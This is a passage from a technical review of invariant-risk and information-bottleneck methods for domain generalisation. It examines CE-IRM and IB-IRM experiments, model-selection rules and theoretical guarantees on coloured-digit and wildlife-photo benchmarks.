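One can compute V over all domains together, as Nguyen and colleagues do, or compute it within each domain and average the results. The pooled entropy is at least as large as the average per-domain entropy, and the difference is the information that Z contains about the domain. Ahuja and colleagues found that the two versions worked equally well, and used the per-domain one for the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita.

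The choice could matter more for a within-class penalty. If all cows have Z = 1 in domain A and Z = 3 in domain B, as in the batch of four, the within-class variance is 1 when pooled and 0 within each domain. The pooled version therefore penalises a feature that shifts between domains for the same class. Such a shift is useful evidence that the feature is spurious, but a good feature can also shift if, for example, one camera photographs mostly young animals and another mostly adults.

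### Penalty weights and their schedule

The published search ranges for the variance weight are wide. For Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues drew it at random between 0.1 and 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the Colored MNIST tests, they used 25 evenly spaced values between 0.1 and 18,000, so they tried nothing between 0.1 and about 750. When they searched over both penalties together, with five values for each, the second value was about 4,500. A logarithmic grid would cover the smaller weights much better.

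Large weights can make the representation collapse to a constant. Take a feature that equals +z for every cow and −z for every camel, two equally common classes, two domains, no invariance penalty and the weight-decay coefficient of 0.001. The loss is 2 ln(1 + e^(−wz)) + βz² + 0.001w². Under IB-IRM, the best solution is w = z = 0 once β exceeds 250, even though the feature predicts the label perfectly. In CE-IRM with a shared decoder this never happens at any β, because the task loss grows along with the penalty. The extra cross-entropy thus does something useful: it guards against setting β far too high. (The much lower limits on β derived earlier for noisy labels concern exact entropies of discrete features, which a network cannot reduce by shrinking Z.)

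A penalty that is harmless at the end of training can still slow its start. With the same feature and an initial classifier weight of 0.1, the task loss pushes z away from zero only weakly, and at β = 1 the variance penalty balances that push at z ≈ 0.05. The classifier weight then grows slowly, because its gradient is proportional to z. Starting with a small β lets the network learn to separate the classes first.

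For their experiments on a coloured version of COCO, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, Ahuja and colleagues raised both penalty weights linearly to 1.0 between epochs 1 and 200, without tuning these settings. For Terra Incognita, they treated the number of annealing steps, which controls when the penalty takes full effect, as another hyperparameter and drew its value from between 1 and 10,000.

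### Batch size per class

Estimating within-class variance requires several examples of every class, whereas total variance requires only a reasonable number of examples overall. Published batch sizes may be too small for the within-class estimate. In the ten-class version of CS-CMNIST, Ahuja and colleagues used batches of 128 and a penultimate layer with 256 coordinates. That is about 13 examples per class, which can show variation in at most 12 of the 256 directions. The determinant of such a covariance matrix is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding noise makes the estimate finite, but it still misses most of the directions in which the class could vary.

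For Terra Incognita, the batch size was between 8 and about 45, and the representation had 2,048 coordinates. At the smallest batch size, even 8 pictures from each of the three training cameras make only 24 pictures per step for ten classes. Some species are rarer than others, so some classes will often have one picture or none, and a single picture gives no information about the spread within its class.

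When batches are this small, one can average the within-class covariance over the classes before taking the determinant. The log-determinant is concave, so the result is still an upper bound, and the 128 digit images then span up to 118 directions instead of 12. The coordinate-by-coordinate version needs only two examples per class, but two that lie close together produce a very large gradient unless one adds noise to the variance. A third option is to keep running averages of the class means over many batches and penalise each example's squared distance from its class mean. This works even with one example per class, if the averages track the class means closely as the encoder changes.

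## Published results and how the models were selected

In 2022 Nguyen and colleagues tested CE-IRM on small synthetic benchmarks. On the ten-class CS-CMNIST, it beat the best of the four methods in their comparison by almost 14 percentage points. This gain is hard to interpret because the other methods' scores came from another paper, which used a different hyperparameter search. On the other benchmarks, CE-IRM did about as well as existing methods or failed along with them.

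### The 2022 experiments

For each benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues set aside 5% of the data from the training domains, trained models with many combinations of hyperparameters, and kept the model with the highest accuracy on that 5%. This method, called *training-domain validation*, uses no test-domain data to choose the model. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. For the coloured digits, they tried six values each for the invariance weight α and the entropy weight β, using powers of ten from 0.1 to 10,000.

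The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy in percent. The oracle scores come from Ahuja and colleagues, who shuffled the spurious features so that these no longer predicted the label, then trained a model on the resulting data.

| Benchmark | Training domains | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CE-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CS-CMNIST | 2 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 85.7 ± 0.9 | 99.0 |
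| Example 3 | 6 | 67 ± 18 | 86 ± 18 | 74 ± 20 | 81 ± 19 | 84 ± 19 | 99 |
| Example 3S | 6 | 64 ± 19 | 86 ± 18 | 73 ± 20 | 81 ± 19 | 90 ± 17 | 99 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 52 ± 7 | 52 ± 7 | 51 ± 6 | 52 ± 7 | 52 ± 7 | 99 |
| Example 3S | 3 | 51 ± 6 | 51 ± 7 | 51 ± 6 | 51 ± 7 | 52 ± 7 | 99 |
| AC-CMNIST | 2 | 17.2 ± 0.6 | 16.5 ± 2.5 | 17.7 ± 0.5 | 18.4 ± 1.4 | 17.5 ± 1.3 | 70.4 |

On CS-CMNIST, CE-IRM's error rate was 14.3%, about half the 28.2% of IB-ERM and IB-IRM. The standard deviations are about one point, so variation between random seeds can't explain the gap. CE-IRM's accuracy was still 13 points below the oracle's.

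Luck could easily explain the differences between CE-IRM and IRM on Example 3 and its scrambled version, 3S, with six domains. CE-IRM scored 4 points more than IRM on one and 2 points less on the other. Each CE-IRM mean comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 17 to 19, so its standard error is about 8 points, compared with about 2.5 for the IRM means, which average 50 runs. If a run either reaches 99% or stays at chance, a different outcome in one of the five runs changes the mean by about 10 points.

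The three-domain versions are closest to the problem CE-IRM is meant to solve, because they always contain a spurious invariant feature. CE-IRM scored 52% on them, no better than ERM. This fits the earlier calculation that the spurious invariant feature and the true ones have equal entropy at variance 1.

### What weakens the comparison

Nguyen and colleagues ran only CE-IRM and copied the other four methods' scores from Ahuja and colleagues, so any difference between the two experimental set-ups could contribute to the gain on CS-CMNIST.

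The most important difference may be the search grid. If CE-IRM uses its own last layer as the decoder for H(Y|Z), with two training domains it is the same as IB-IRM with a variance weight of β/(1 + β/2). The six values of β in the CE-IRM search convert to weights of about 0.10, 0.67, 1.67, 1.96 and two values just below 2. The IB-IRM search included 0.1 but nothing else below about 4,500, so it had no weights close to the other five.

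The 14 points could therefore come from a better choice of penalty weight and not from conditioning on the label. This explanation depends on the decoder being shared. Nguyen and colleagues link to their code, but they don't say in the paper whether the decoder is shared. They also don't report which weights their search selected. Running IB-IRM with variance weights between 0.1 and 2 would test the explanation and take little compute.

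The networks may also differ. Ahuja and colleagues describe three convolutional layers with 64, 128 and 256 feature maps, while Nguyen and colleagues list 256, 128 and 64 and say that they follow the earlier model. Both orders give almost the same number of weights, but the penalty would act on a representation with 256 feature maps in the first and 64 in the second. A narrower layer can itself limit how much information Z contains. The discrepancy could also be an error in one of the descriptions.

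On AC-CMNIST, CE-IRM used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 64, while the baselines used 0.001 and 256. CE-IRM was trained for 500 epochs and the baselines for 500 steps, which, taken literally, means 500 passes through the data for CE-IRM and fewer than three for the baselines. Every method failed on this benchmark, so these differences matter less than those on CS-CMNIST.

Nguyen and colleagues also left out Example 2, the linear version of the cow and camel problem that motivates the method. They say that, with limited time and space, they chose Examples 3 and 3S as the hardest linear tests. Those were the hardest with three training domains, but with six, IRM's error rate was 46% on Example 2 and 14% on Example 3, and IB-IRM's rates were 43% and 19%. Since CE-IRM builds on IRM, Example 2 would have been the more demanding test.

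They also omitted another bottleneck method, the invariant information bottleneck, because its code was not available. They report that CE-IRM beats that method's published score on CS-CMNIST by about 10 points.

For a fair comparison, all the methods would need to be run in one codebase, with the same network and a logarithmic grid that covers the converted weights. The linear tests also need many more runs. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 18 points, reducing the standard error of the difference between them to 2 points takes 162 independent runs of each. Using the same randomly generated datasets for both methods should reduce that number, because some datasets are harder than others for every method.

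### How validation decides the result on AC-CMNIST

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure on AC-CMNIST to its strong spurious correlations and call it consistent with earlier papers, including Arjovsky and colleagues'. But that paper reported 66.9% for IRM on the same benchmark. The results differ because the two groups chose their hyperparameters differently.

Arjovsky and colleagues used *test-domain validation*, choosing hyperparameters by the model's accuracy on data from the test domain. Ahuja and colleagues tried both test-domain and training-domain validation, and the table shows their results with validation sets equal in size to 5% of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues report CE-IRM results only under training-domain validation.

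| Method | AC-CMNIST, training-domain | AC-CMNIST, test-domain | CS-CMNIST, training-domain | CS-CMNIST, test-domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 17.2 | 16.8 | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| IB-ERM | 17.7 | 50.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| IRM | 16.5 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| IB-IRM | 18.4 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| CE-IRM | 17.5 | not reported | 85.7 | not reported |

The selection rule changes IRM's accuracy on AC-CMNIST by 50 points, while IRM and IB-IRM differ by less than 2 points under either rule. The difference in rules also explains why IB-IRM scores 67.7% in one paper's main results and 18.4% in the other's. It is unknown whether CE-IRM would reach 67% with test-domain validation.

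Because the labels are noisy, a model can get higher training accuracy from the colour than from the digit. On the pooled training images, a model that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time, while one that uses only the colour is right 85% of the time. Using both features doesn't raise accuracy above 85%, because the colour is more likely to be right when they disagree. The most accurate rule on the training images therefore always follows the colour, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

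A larger validation set of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because it only makes the wrong choice more certain. With 2,500 validation images, the standard error of each accuracy is less than one point, so the colour's 10-point advantage is already clear. When Ahuja and colleagues raised the validation share from 5% to 20%, the best result was still only 19.2%.

The 50.2% for IB-ERM is almost exactly chance, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, which suggests that the selected models had collapsed and gave nearly every image the same label. Test-domain validation can also favour useless models like these, simply because models that follow the colour do far worse in that domain.

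On CS-CMNIST the two rules give nearly the same results, because the labels are clean and using the digit never lowers accuracy. But training-domain validation gives only a weak signal there, because only about 4.5% of the pooled training images, or 90 in a validation set of 2,000, have a colour that doesn't match the digit, compared with 90% in the test domain. If each model makes errors only on mismatched images, and at the same rate in every domain, the 14-point gap between CE-IRM and IB-IRM in the test domain corresponds to only 0.7 points on the validation set, or about 14 images. That is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so a search over 36 combinations could easily select one that isn't the best.

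### Choosing a selection rule

You can compare selection rules on AC-CMNIST by calculating how each would score three simple predictors. One uses only the colour, one uses only the digit group, and one predicts the opposite of what the colour indicates. The figures are accuracies in percent, without sampling error.

| Selection rule | Colour | Digit group | Reversed colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average accuracy in the training domains | 85 | 75 | 15 |
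| Accuracy in the worse training domain | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Average accuracy when each training domain is held out in turn | 85 | 75 | 15 |
| Accuracy in the worse of two groups: colour matches or doesn't match the label | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the test domain | 10 | 75 | 90 |

Selecting models by holding out one training domain at a time fails on AC-CMNIST because the colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains. With only two training domains, it also leaves IRM with a single domain and nothing to compare. The method is a natural choice for domain generalisation because it imitates an unseen domain. It can work when a spurious relation breaks down in at least one training domain, but the relation between a spurious invariant feature and the label by definition never does.

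Grouping the validation images by whether the colour matches the label selects the digit without any test-domain data. A validation set of 2,500 has about 375 mismatched images, enough to distinguish 0% accuracy from 75%. The rule requires someone to identify the spurious feature and annotate it in the validation set, which must include some mismatched examples. If every cow in the training domains stands on grass, composite pictures may be the only way to create them.

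Test-domain validation shows whether the training method can produce a good model at all. IRM's 67.0% is useful evidence of that, but it is not an estimate of performance in a domain without labels. Ahuja and colleagues themselves call the procedure "not ideal". It used 2,500 labelled test images, which could also be used for training. Those images would quickly show that the colour is reversed, and a model that exploited this would be right 90% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the oracle.

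For a new application, selecting models by training-domain accuracy is defensible if the labels are clean and the true features can predict them at least as well as any spurious feature. If the labels are noisy, or you don't know how reliable the true features are, a validation set with annotated groups is safer. Fixing the penalty weights before looking at the new data, for instance to values from a similar task, is also defensible, though they may not transfer. Scores for models selected on test-domain validation data should be in a separate, labelled column.

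### A follow-up by the same researchers

Later in 2022, the same five researchers used CE-IRM again. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, added a decoder that tries to rebuild the input image from Z, and penalised the squared error of the result. They report these accuracies on CS-CMNIST, under training-domain validation with five seeds:

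| Method | Without reconstruction loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| IRM | 61.5 ± 1.5 | 71.0 ± 0.8 |
| IB-IRM | 71.8 ± 0.7 | 75.6 ± 1.1 |
| MMD-IRM | 77.2 ± 0.9 | 79.7 ± 0.6 |
| CE-IRM | 85.7 ± 0.9 | 87.1 ± 1.3 |

The follow-up reuses the old 85.7% score, so it does not replicate that result. The IRM and IB-IRM scores without reconstruction are also old. The researchers produced scores both with and without reconstruction only for MMD-IRM, which adds to IRM a penalty on differences between the domains' feature distributions. The gain from reconstruction was 2.5 points for this method.

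CE-IRM's accuracy rose slightly when both a reconstruction loss and the penalty on H(Z|Y) were present, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of why filtering works. The reconstruction loss encourages Z to keep whatever helps rebuild the image, including its colour, whereas the penalty discourages variation that the label doesn't explain. Perhaps the reconstruction loss preserved details of the digit's shape that the other penalties would have removed. The gain is only about twice its standard error and comes from comparing runs in two papers, so it may have another cause.

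The argument for the new loss is that a representation from which one can rebuild the input keeps all the information the input contains about the label, even in an unseen domain. But keeping that information does not ensure that a classifier trained on other domains will use it correctly. On AC-CMNIST, a colour that matches the label 10% of the time is as informative as one that matches it 90% of the time, because one can reverse the prediction. A classifier that learned to rely on colour where the match is 90% will still be wrong 90% of the time where the match is 10%.

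Neither paper tests CE-IRM on natural photographs. The follow-up includes a two-class coloured-digit benchmark but does not test CE-IRM on it. All the published CE-IRM results described here come from one research group, and it is unverified whether anyone else has reproduced the 85.7% figure.

### Does compression help in new domains?

More recent studies measure how compressed a network's representation is and how well the network performs on new data. They examine the idea behind CE-IRM, that a representation with less variation within each class should generalise better, but they don't test CE-IRM itself. Their results are mixed, partly because the studies use different kinds of new data.

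*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger compression predicted worse results on new classes. The researchers trained several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. All the networks had over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier, called a *linear probe*, on its representation to recognise classes from other datasets. Networks whose original classes varied in fewer useful directions generally did worse on the new ones.

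They found a similar pattern in networks that others had trained on ImageNet. PyTorch offers two versions of the weights for each of the 20 architectures they examined, and the newer version always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Their rule was to choose the version with the less compressed classes. In their results table, the rule clearly favoured one version for 14 architectures, and over nine new datasets that choice was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of cases, apparently counted over all 20 architectures.

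The effect can be large. The newer weights raised RegNet Y 1.6GF's ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered its accuracy at recognising car models from 53.9% to 40.6%. The rule did badly on the two largest vision transformers, where it was right on one of the nine datasets for one model and four for the other.

Compression could harm performance on new classes because H(Z|Y) is lowest when the representation reveals nothing but the old label. Such a representation would be useless for distinguishing breeds of cow, even though it is ideal for separating cows from camels. A heavy penalty on H(Z|Y) is therefore risky if you plan to reuse the representation for other labels.

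Domain generalisation usually keeps the classes the same, so these results apply to it only indirectly. Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the original photographs, with noise or altered brightness but the same labels. On these images, compression was not linked to failure, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. But image noise differs from a misleading background, so this doesn't show that compression removes spurious features either.

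In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images where an easy spurious feature matched the label in most training examples and a harder true feature matched it in all of them. In their version of Colored MNIST, for example, the colour conflicted with the digit in 2.5% of the training images. As they raised the learning rate, accuracy increased on test data without the spurious correlation. The representations also became more compressible, in that a few of their values were enough to approximate the rest, and the classes became better separated.

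The pattern also held for photographs. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour and gender are correlated, and on Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the bird's habitat. Higher learning rates improved accuracy for the worst-performing group in both datasets.

These experiments do not show that compression caused the improvement. Barsbey and colleagues propose instead that high learning rates make a network confident early on, while it still relies on the spurious feature. Its errors on examples where that feature conflicts with the label then dominate the loss and force it to learn other features. Compression may accompany this process without causing the improvement. Suppose that 10% of the examples conflict and the network follows only the spurious feature, with outputs of +s and −s. The conflicting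 examples account for 32% of the cross-entropy loss at s = 1 and 99% at s = 5.

Their finding suggests that CE-IRM's gain on CS-CMNIST may also come from a higher effective learning rate. With a shared decoder, the entropy penalty raises this rate under stochastic gradient descent. The CS-CMNIST experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a starting rate of 0.1. At β = 10, CE-IRM would behave like IB-IRM with converted weights and a learning rate of 0.6, unless the code rescales the loss. Varying the learning rate for every method would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

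None of these studies compares CE-IRM with plain ERM on a pretrained network. Chou and colleagues measured existing networks without adding a penalty, and Barsbey and colleagues used neither an entropy penalty nor separate training domains. Ahuja and colleagues applied their penalty on H(Z) to a pretrained network, using the Terra Incognita wildlife photographs, but did not test a penalty on H(Z|Y).

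## Penalising total entropy instead: IB-ERM and IB-IRM

In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues proposed CE-IRM's closest rival, whose code CE-IRM adapts. Their method chooses the accurate invariant predictor with the lowest total entropy. Their theory gives a guarantee about the error in a new domain, whereas Nguyen and colleagues only guarantee which feature the learner recovers.

### The objective and the data model

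Let g(f(X)) be the score whose sign decides the predicted class. IB-IRM solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{f,\,g}\;& \sum_{i=1}^{m} H^{(i)}\big(g(f(X))\big) \\
\text{subject to}\;& \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} R^{(i)}(g\circ f)\le r, \\
& g \text{ is optimal on } f(X) \text{ in every training domain.}
\end{aligned}$$

H⁽ⁱ⁾ is the entropy of the score in domain i. The first constraint keeps the average error at or below a threshold r. The second, which IB-ERM omits, is IRM's invariance condition.

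For classification, they assume that the training data arise as follows:

$$Y = \mathbf 1[\,w^*\!\cdot Z_{inv}\ge 0\,]\oplus N, \qquad X = S(Z_{inv},Z_{sp}), \qquad Z_{sp} = A\,Z_{inv} + W.$$

A linear rule w* assigns each animal a label from its true features. The noise bit N then flips the label with probability q, which is below ½ and the same in every domain. The spurious features are a linear function of the true ones plus independent noise W, and the invertible matrix S mixes the true and spurious features to produce the input. In a new domain, the labelling rule and S stay the same, but the distributions of both kinds of feature may change, and the spurious features may no longer depend on the true ones.

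### Why no algorithm can guarantee success

Theorem 2 shows that, with this freedom, every deterministic algorithm fails in some new domain if the true features are bounded and *strictly separable*, meaning that a gap separates the two classes.

For example, suppose that cows have true features (1, 1) or (1, −1) and camels have (−1, 1) or (−1, −1). A rule with weights (1, 0.3) labels all four correctly, and so does one with weights (1, −0.3). The two rules disagree at the new point (1, 4), where their scores are 2.2 and −0.2. Either rule could have produced the training data, but an algorithm can give only one answer at that point. If that answer is wrong, the error in a domain made up of such points is 1 − q. More data of the same kind would not help, because the gap between the two classes always leaves room for a rule with slightly different weights.

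Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because a numerical label gives the value of the weighted sum. A class label gives only the sum's sign, so many different weights fit the same classes.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an assumption of *support overlap*, which requires every value of the true features in a new domain to have occurred in some training domain. A new camera location may show a rare breed more often, but not an animal unlike any in the training data. Deng and Jia (2022) consider this assumption too strong. In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, they replace it with the weaker condition that any linear classifier that is optimal on the true features in training is also optimal on them in the new domain.

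### When ERM and IRM fail

Theorem 3 assumes support overlap for the true features. Under this assumption, ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of true and spurious features in a new domain also occurred in training. They may still use the spurious features, but this does no harm because they already classify every such combination correctly.

Both methods fail if the spurious features can leave their training range. Suppose every training example lies at least a distance c from the true boundary, and the spurious feature vector has length at most z in training. Adding a spurious weight vector of length up to c/(2z) then changes no training prediction. With c = 1 and z = 10, that allows a weight of 0.05. A spurious value of 40 in a new domain would then shift the score by 2, enough to misclassify an animal near the boundary.

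"Fail" here means that the objective's solutions include classifiers like this one, though training may not always find them. The classifier with the extra weight has the lowest possible error in every training domain, so it also satisfies the invariance condition. Penalising the size or number of the weights doesn't remove the problem in general, because S scrambles the features and a classifier that ignores the background may therefore need many nonzero weights on the input.

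### Theorem 4: dropping the noise

Theorem 4 shows that the entropy objective excludes these classifiers. It assumes the data model above, bounded and strictly separable true features that satisfy support overlap, and bounded, zero-mean noise W. With the threshold r set to q, every solution of IB-ERM or IB-IRM has error q, the lowest possible, in every permitted new domain.

The proof rewrites the score of a classifier with weights u on the true features and v on the spurious ones:

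$$u\cdot Z_{inv} + v\cdot Z_{sp} = (u + vA)\cdot Z_{inv} + v\cdot W.$$

Dropping the last term does not reduce accuracy. A classifier with error q must agree with the noise-free label for every value of W, including values that push the score towards the wrong side. Since W has mean zero, it pushes the score in both directions, so removing it cannot move an example across the boundary.

Dropping the noise term also lowers the entropy, because adding independent, non-constant noise always raises it. Suppose Z_inv is +1 or −1 with equal probability, W is independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, and Z_sp = Z_inv + W. The score Z_inv + 0.5Z_sp takes the values ±1.25 and ±1.75, so it has 2 bits of entropy. Without the noise, the score is 1.5Z_inv, which gives the same predictions with 1 bit. A classifier with nonzero v is therefore never optimal.

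Under the conditions of Theorem 4, penalising H(Z|Y) instead of H(Z) would give the same result for discrete features. Every classifier that meets the threshold determines the noise-free label, so the only remaining uncertainty about Y is the noise N, which no feature predicts. H(Y|Z) is therefore the same for all these classifiers. Since H(Z|Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z) − H(Y), it follows that H(Z|Y) and H(Z) differ by a constant.

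Those conditions exclude some of the paper's own examples. In the two-bit example, coded as ±1, the spurious bit can be lower than the true bit only when the true bit is +1, and higher only when the true bit is −1. Their difference is therefore not independent noise, and no choice of A makes it independent. Example 2 of the linear unit tests has the same structure. Calculating H(Z) for the two-bit example still favours the true bit, but Theorem 4 does not explain why.

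### Two ways the guarantee can break

For continuous features, the proof has a gap involving the scale of the weights. Ahuja and colleagues require the weights to have a minimum length so that the score can't shrink to zero, but they don't check that a classifier still meets this minimum after the noise term is dropped.

Suppose the minimum length is 1, Z_inv is uniform over [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and Z_sp = 10Z_inv + W, with W uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. A classifier that uses only Z_inv needs a weight of at least 1, so its score has at least 1 bit of entropy. With weights of 1 and −0.09, the two features nearly cancel and the score is 0.1Z_inv − 0.09W. Like the first classifier, this one makes no training errors except those caused by label noise, but its score has an entropy below −2 bits. Minimising entropy therefore selects it over the first classifier, although it depends on the spurious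 feature. If Z_sp were 20 for an animal with Z_inv = 1, the score would be −0.8 and the prediction would be wrong. Discrete entropy doesn't depend on scale, so the discrete version of the theorem avoids this problem.

The other weakness is the direction of the data model. Deng and Jia reverse it, so that the true feature equals the spurious one plus noise. In their example, the spurious feature is always −2 in one training domain and always 2 in the other, and the noise is ±1. The two features therefore have the same sign in both domains, but within each domain the spurious feature has zero entropy and the true feature has 1 bit. IB-IRM can therefore select the spurious feature. In the test domain that feature is always 1 and the noise is ±2, so the classifier is right only half the time.

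In a second example, the spurious feature depends directly on the label. It is ±1 in one training domain and ±0.5 in the other, with the sign matching the class, while the true feature takes six equally likely values. The spurious feature has 1 bit of entropy in each domain and the true feature has 2.58 bits, so penalising total entropy favours the spurious feature. A classifier that relies on it gets every prediction wrong when the signs reverse in the test domain.

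Conditioning on the label would not help in either example. With clean labels and pooled domains, H(Z|Y) in the first example is 0 bits for the spurious feature and 1 bit for the true one. In the second, it is 1 bit for the spurious feature and 1.58 bits for the true one. Both examples violate the entropy assumption of Nguyen and colleagues.

### Why entropy needs the invariance condition

Low entropy can also be misleading when the spurious feature predicts the label better than the true features do. This happens in the example from Ahuja and colleagues, where the label is the XOR of two independent fair bits (1 if they differ), flipped with probability q. A spurious bit copies the label with an error rate that varies between domains but is always below q.

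The table uses q = 0.25 and an average copying error of 0.1. Entropies are in bits.

| Representation | H(Z) | H(Z\|Y) | Highest training accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both true bits | 2 | 1.81 | 75% |
| Their XOR, as one bit | 1 | 0.81 | 75% |
| Spurious bit | 1 | 0.47 | 90% |

The spurious bit has lower total entropy H(Z), lower conditional entropy H(Z|Y) and higher accuracy than the pair of true bits, so no weighting of accuracy and entropy can make the pair preferable. The XOR coded as one bit has the same H(Z) as the spurious bit, but higher H(Z|Y) and lower accuracy.

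The invariance condition can exclude the spurious bit because the bit's reliability varies between domains. If its error rates are 5% and 15% in two training domains, the XOR has a lower IRM loss than the spurious bit alone once the invariance weight α exceeds about 21. Adding a penalty on exact H(Z) leaves this threshold unchanged, because the two bits have equal entropy. Adding βH(Z|Y), measured in nats, raises the threshold by about 10 for each unit of β, so conditioning on the label makes the filter slightly worse in this example.

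Some problems need both invariance and an entropy penalty. Suppose the label is a single true bit with 25% noise, and there are two spurious bits. One copies the noisy label with an error rate that varies between domains, and the other copies the true bit with a constant 10% error rate. Invariance excludes the first spurious bit but not the second, which adds no information about the label once the true bit is known. Including the second raises H(Z) from 1 to 1.47 bits and H(Z|Y) from 0.81 to 1.28 bits, so penalising either entropy excludes it. For representations that select a subset of the input features, an appendix theorem generalises this example, in which IRM fails and IB-IRM succeeds.

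The second half of Theorem 4 concerns linear regression with partially informative features. If the input has dimension d and there are more than 2d suitably varied domains, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The entropy term contributes nothing to this result. Only the correct predictor and one that always outputs zero satisfy the invariance condition, and the error threshold excludes the zero predictor.

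### Faster learning in the two-bit example

In the two-bit example, gradient descent without any penalty does eventually make the spurious weight negligible relative to the true one, but very slowly. Theorem 5 shows that a variance penalty speeds this up. Code both bits as ±1, let p be the fraction of examples in which they agree, and start both weights at zero. With exponential loss and a penalty of β times the variance of the score, the sum of the weights, s = w_inv + w_sp, and their difference, d = w_inv − w_sp, follow

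$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2p\,(e^{-s} - 2\beta s), \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,(e^{-d} - 2\beta d).$$

Both equations have the same resting point, so s and d become equal and w_sp goes to zero. The difference d lags behind s because only the examples in which the bits disagree drive it. Without the penalty, the equations have no resting point, and s and d keep growing logarithmically. The gap between them approaches ln(p/(1 − p)), so w_sp settles at half that value while w_inv keeps growing.

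For p = 0.9 and β = 0.58, Ahuja and colleagues report that the ratio of the spurious weight to the true weight falls to at most 0.001 with the penalty, while ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09 at that time. Their bound on the time is about 2,600 units, but solving the equations shows that the penalised ratio reaches 0.001 after about 17 units, when ERM's ratio is still 0.40. ERM would need about 10⁴⁸ units to reach 0.01.

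The penalty also limits the true weight to about 0.52, because total variance includes the separation between the classes. The variance within classes is 4p(1 − p)w_sp², or 0.36w_sp² here. Penalising only the variance within classes would shrink the spurious weight without limiting the true one, which is an argument for conditioning on the label. The theorem doesn't cover the invariance penalty, and it applies to a linear model in which no later layer can undo the shrinking.

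### The 2021 experiments

Besides the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues tested the methods on the linear unit tests and two sets of photographs. Example 1 is a regression problem in which the label causes the spurious features, and these carry extra information about it. Example 2 is the linear version of cows and camels, and "2S" is its scrambled form. In the COCO test, each of ten kinds of object has its own background colour in 80% of the training images, and the test images have random background colours not used in training.

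| Test | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Example 1, 3 domains (squared error) | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Example 1, 6 domains (squared error) | 33.7 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 22.2 |
| Example 2, 3 domains (error, %) | 42 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Example 2S, 3 domains (error, %) | 45 | 0 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Example 2, 6 domains (error, %) | 37 | 2 | 46 | 43 | 0 |
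| Example 2S, 6 domains (error, %) | 46 | 2 | 46 | 45 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita (accuracy, %) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 | – |
| COCO (accuracy, %) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 | – |

These results mostly fit the theory. The invariance penalty helps in Example 1, where the true features are only partially informative, and the entropy penalty helps in Example 2, where they are fully informative. The errors in Example 1 are larger with six domains because the extra domains' noise levels are chosen at random and are often much higher.

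When the true features are fully informative, IB-IRM should succeed wherever IB-ERM does, but on Example 2 with six domains its error was 43%, against 2% for IB-ERM. Adding the invariance penalty also lowered accuracy on both sets of photographs, compared with IB-ERM. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it is unknown whether the true features are fully informative, because it is the only method with a guarantee in both cases. For human-labelled photographs, though, IB-ERM looks like the better choice based on their results. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM on COCO, where they did not tune the penalty weights.

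The evidence from photographs is limited. The 6.6-point gain on Terra Incognita is only suggestive, because it comes from three seeds and one held-out camera location, and the spread for ERM was 4.4 points. The 9-point gain on COCO is clearer, since the spreads over four seeds were 1.0 and 2.4 points, but its backgrounds are artificial.

### Comparing the two guarantees

| | Ahuja and colleagues, Theorem 4 (classification) | Nguyen and colleagues, Theorem 1 |
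|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Total, averaged over the domains | Given the label, with the domains pooled |
| Layer | Output score | Representation before the classifier |
| Linear parts | Input is a linear mixture of the features, and the classifier is linear | Representation is a linear mixture; any classifier |
| Relation between features | Spurious = linear function of true + independent noise | Independent given the label |
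| Entropy comparison | None assumed | True feature must have the lower H(Z\|Y) |
| Domains | One can be enough if it covers the range of the true features | Needed only to justify the assumption about the learner |
| Known in advance | Label noise rate, q | H(Z_inv\|Y) |
| Conclusion | Error q in every permitted new domain | Representation is the true feature, up to sign |

The difference in layers is smaller in practice, because both groups apply the penalty to the penultimate layer in their coloured-digit experiments.

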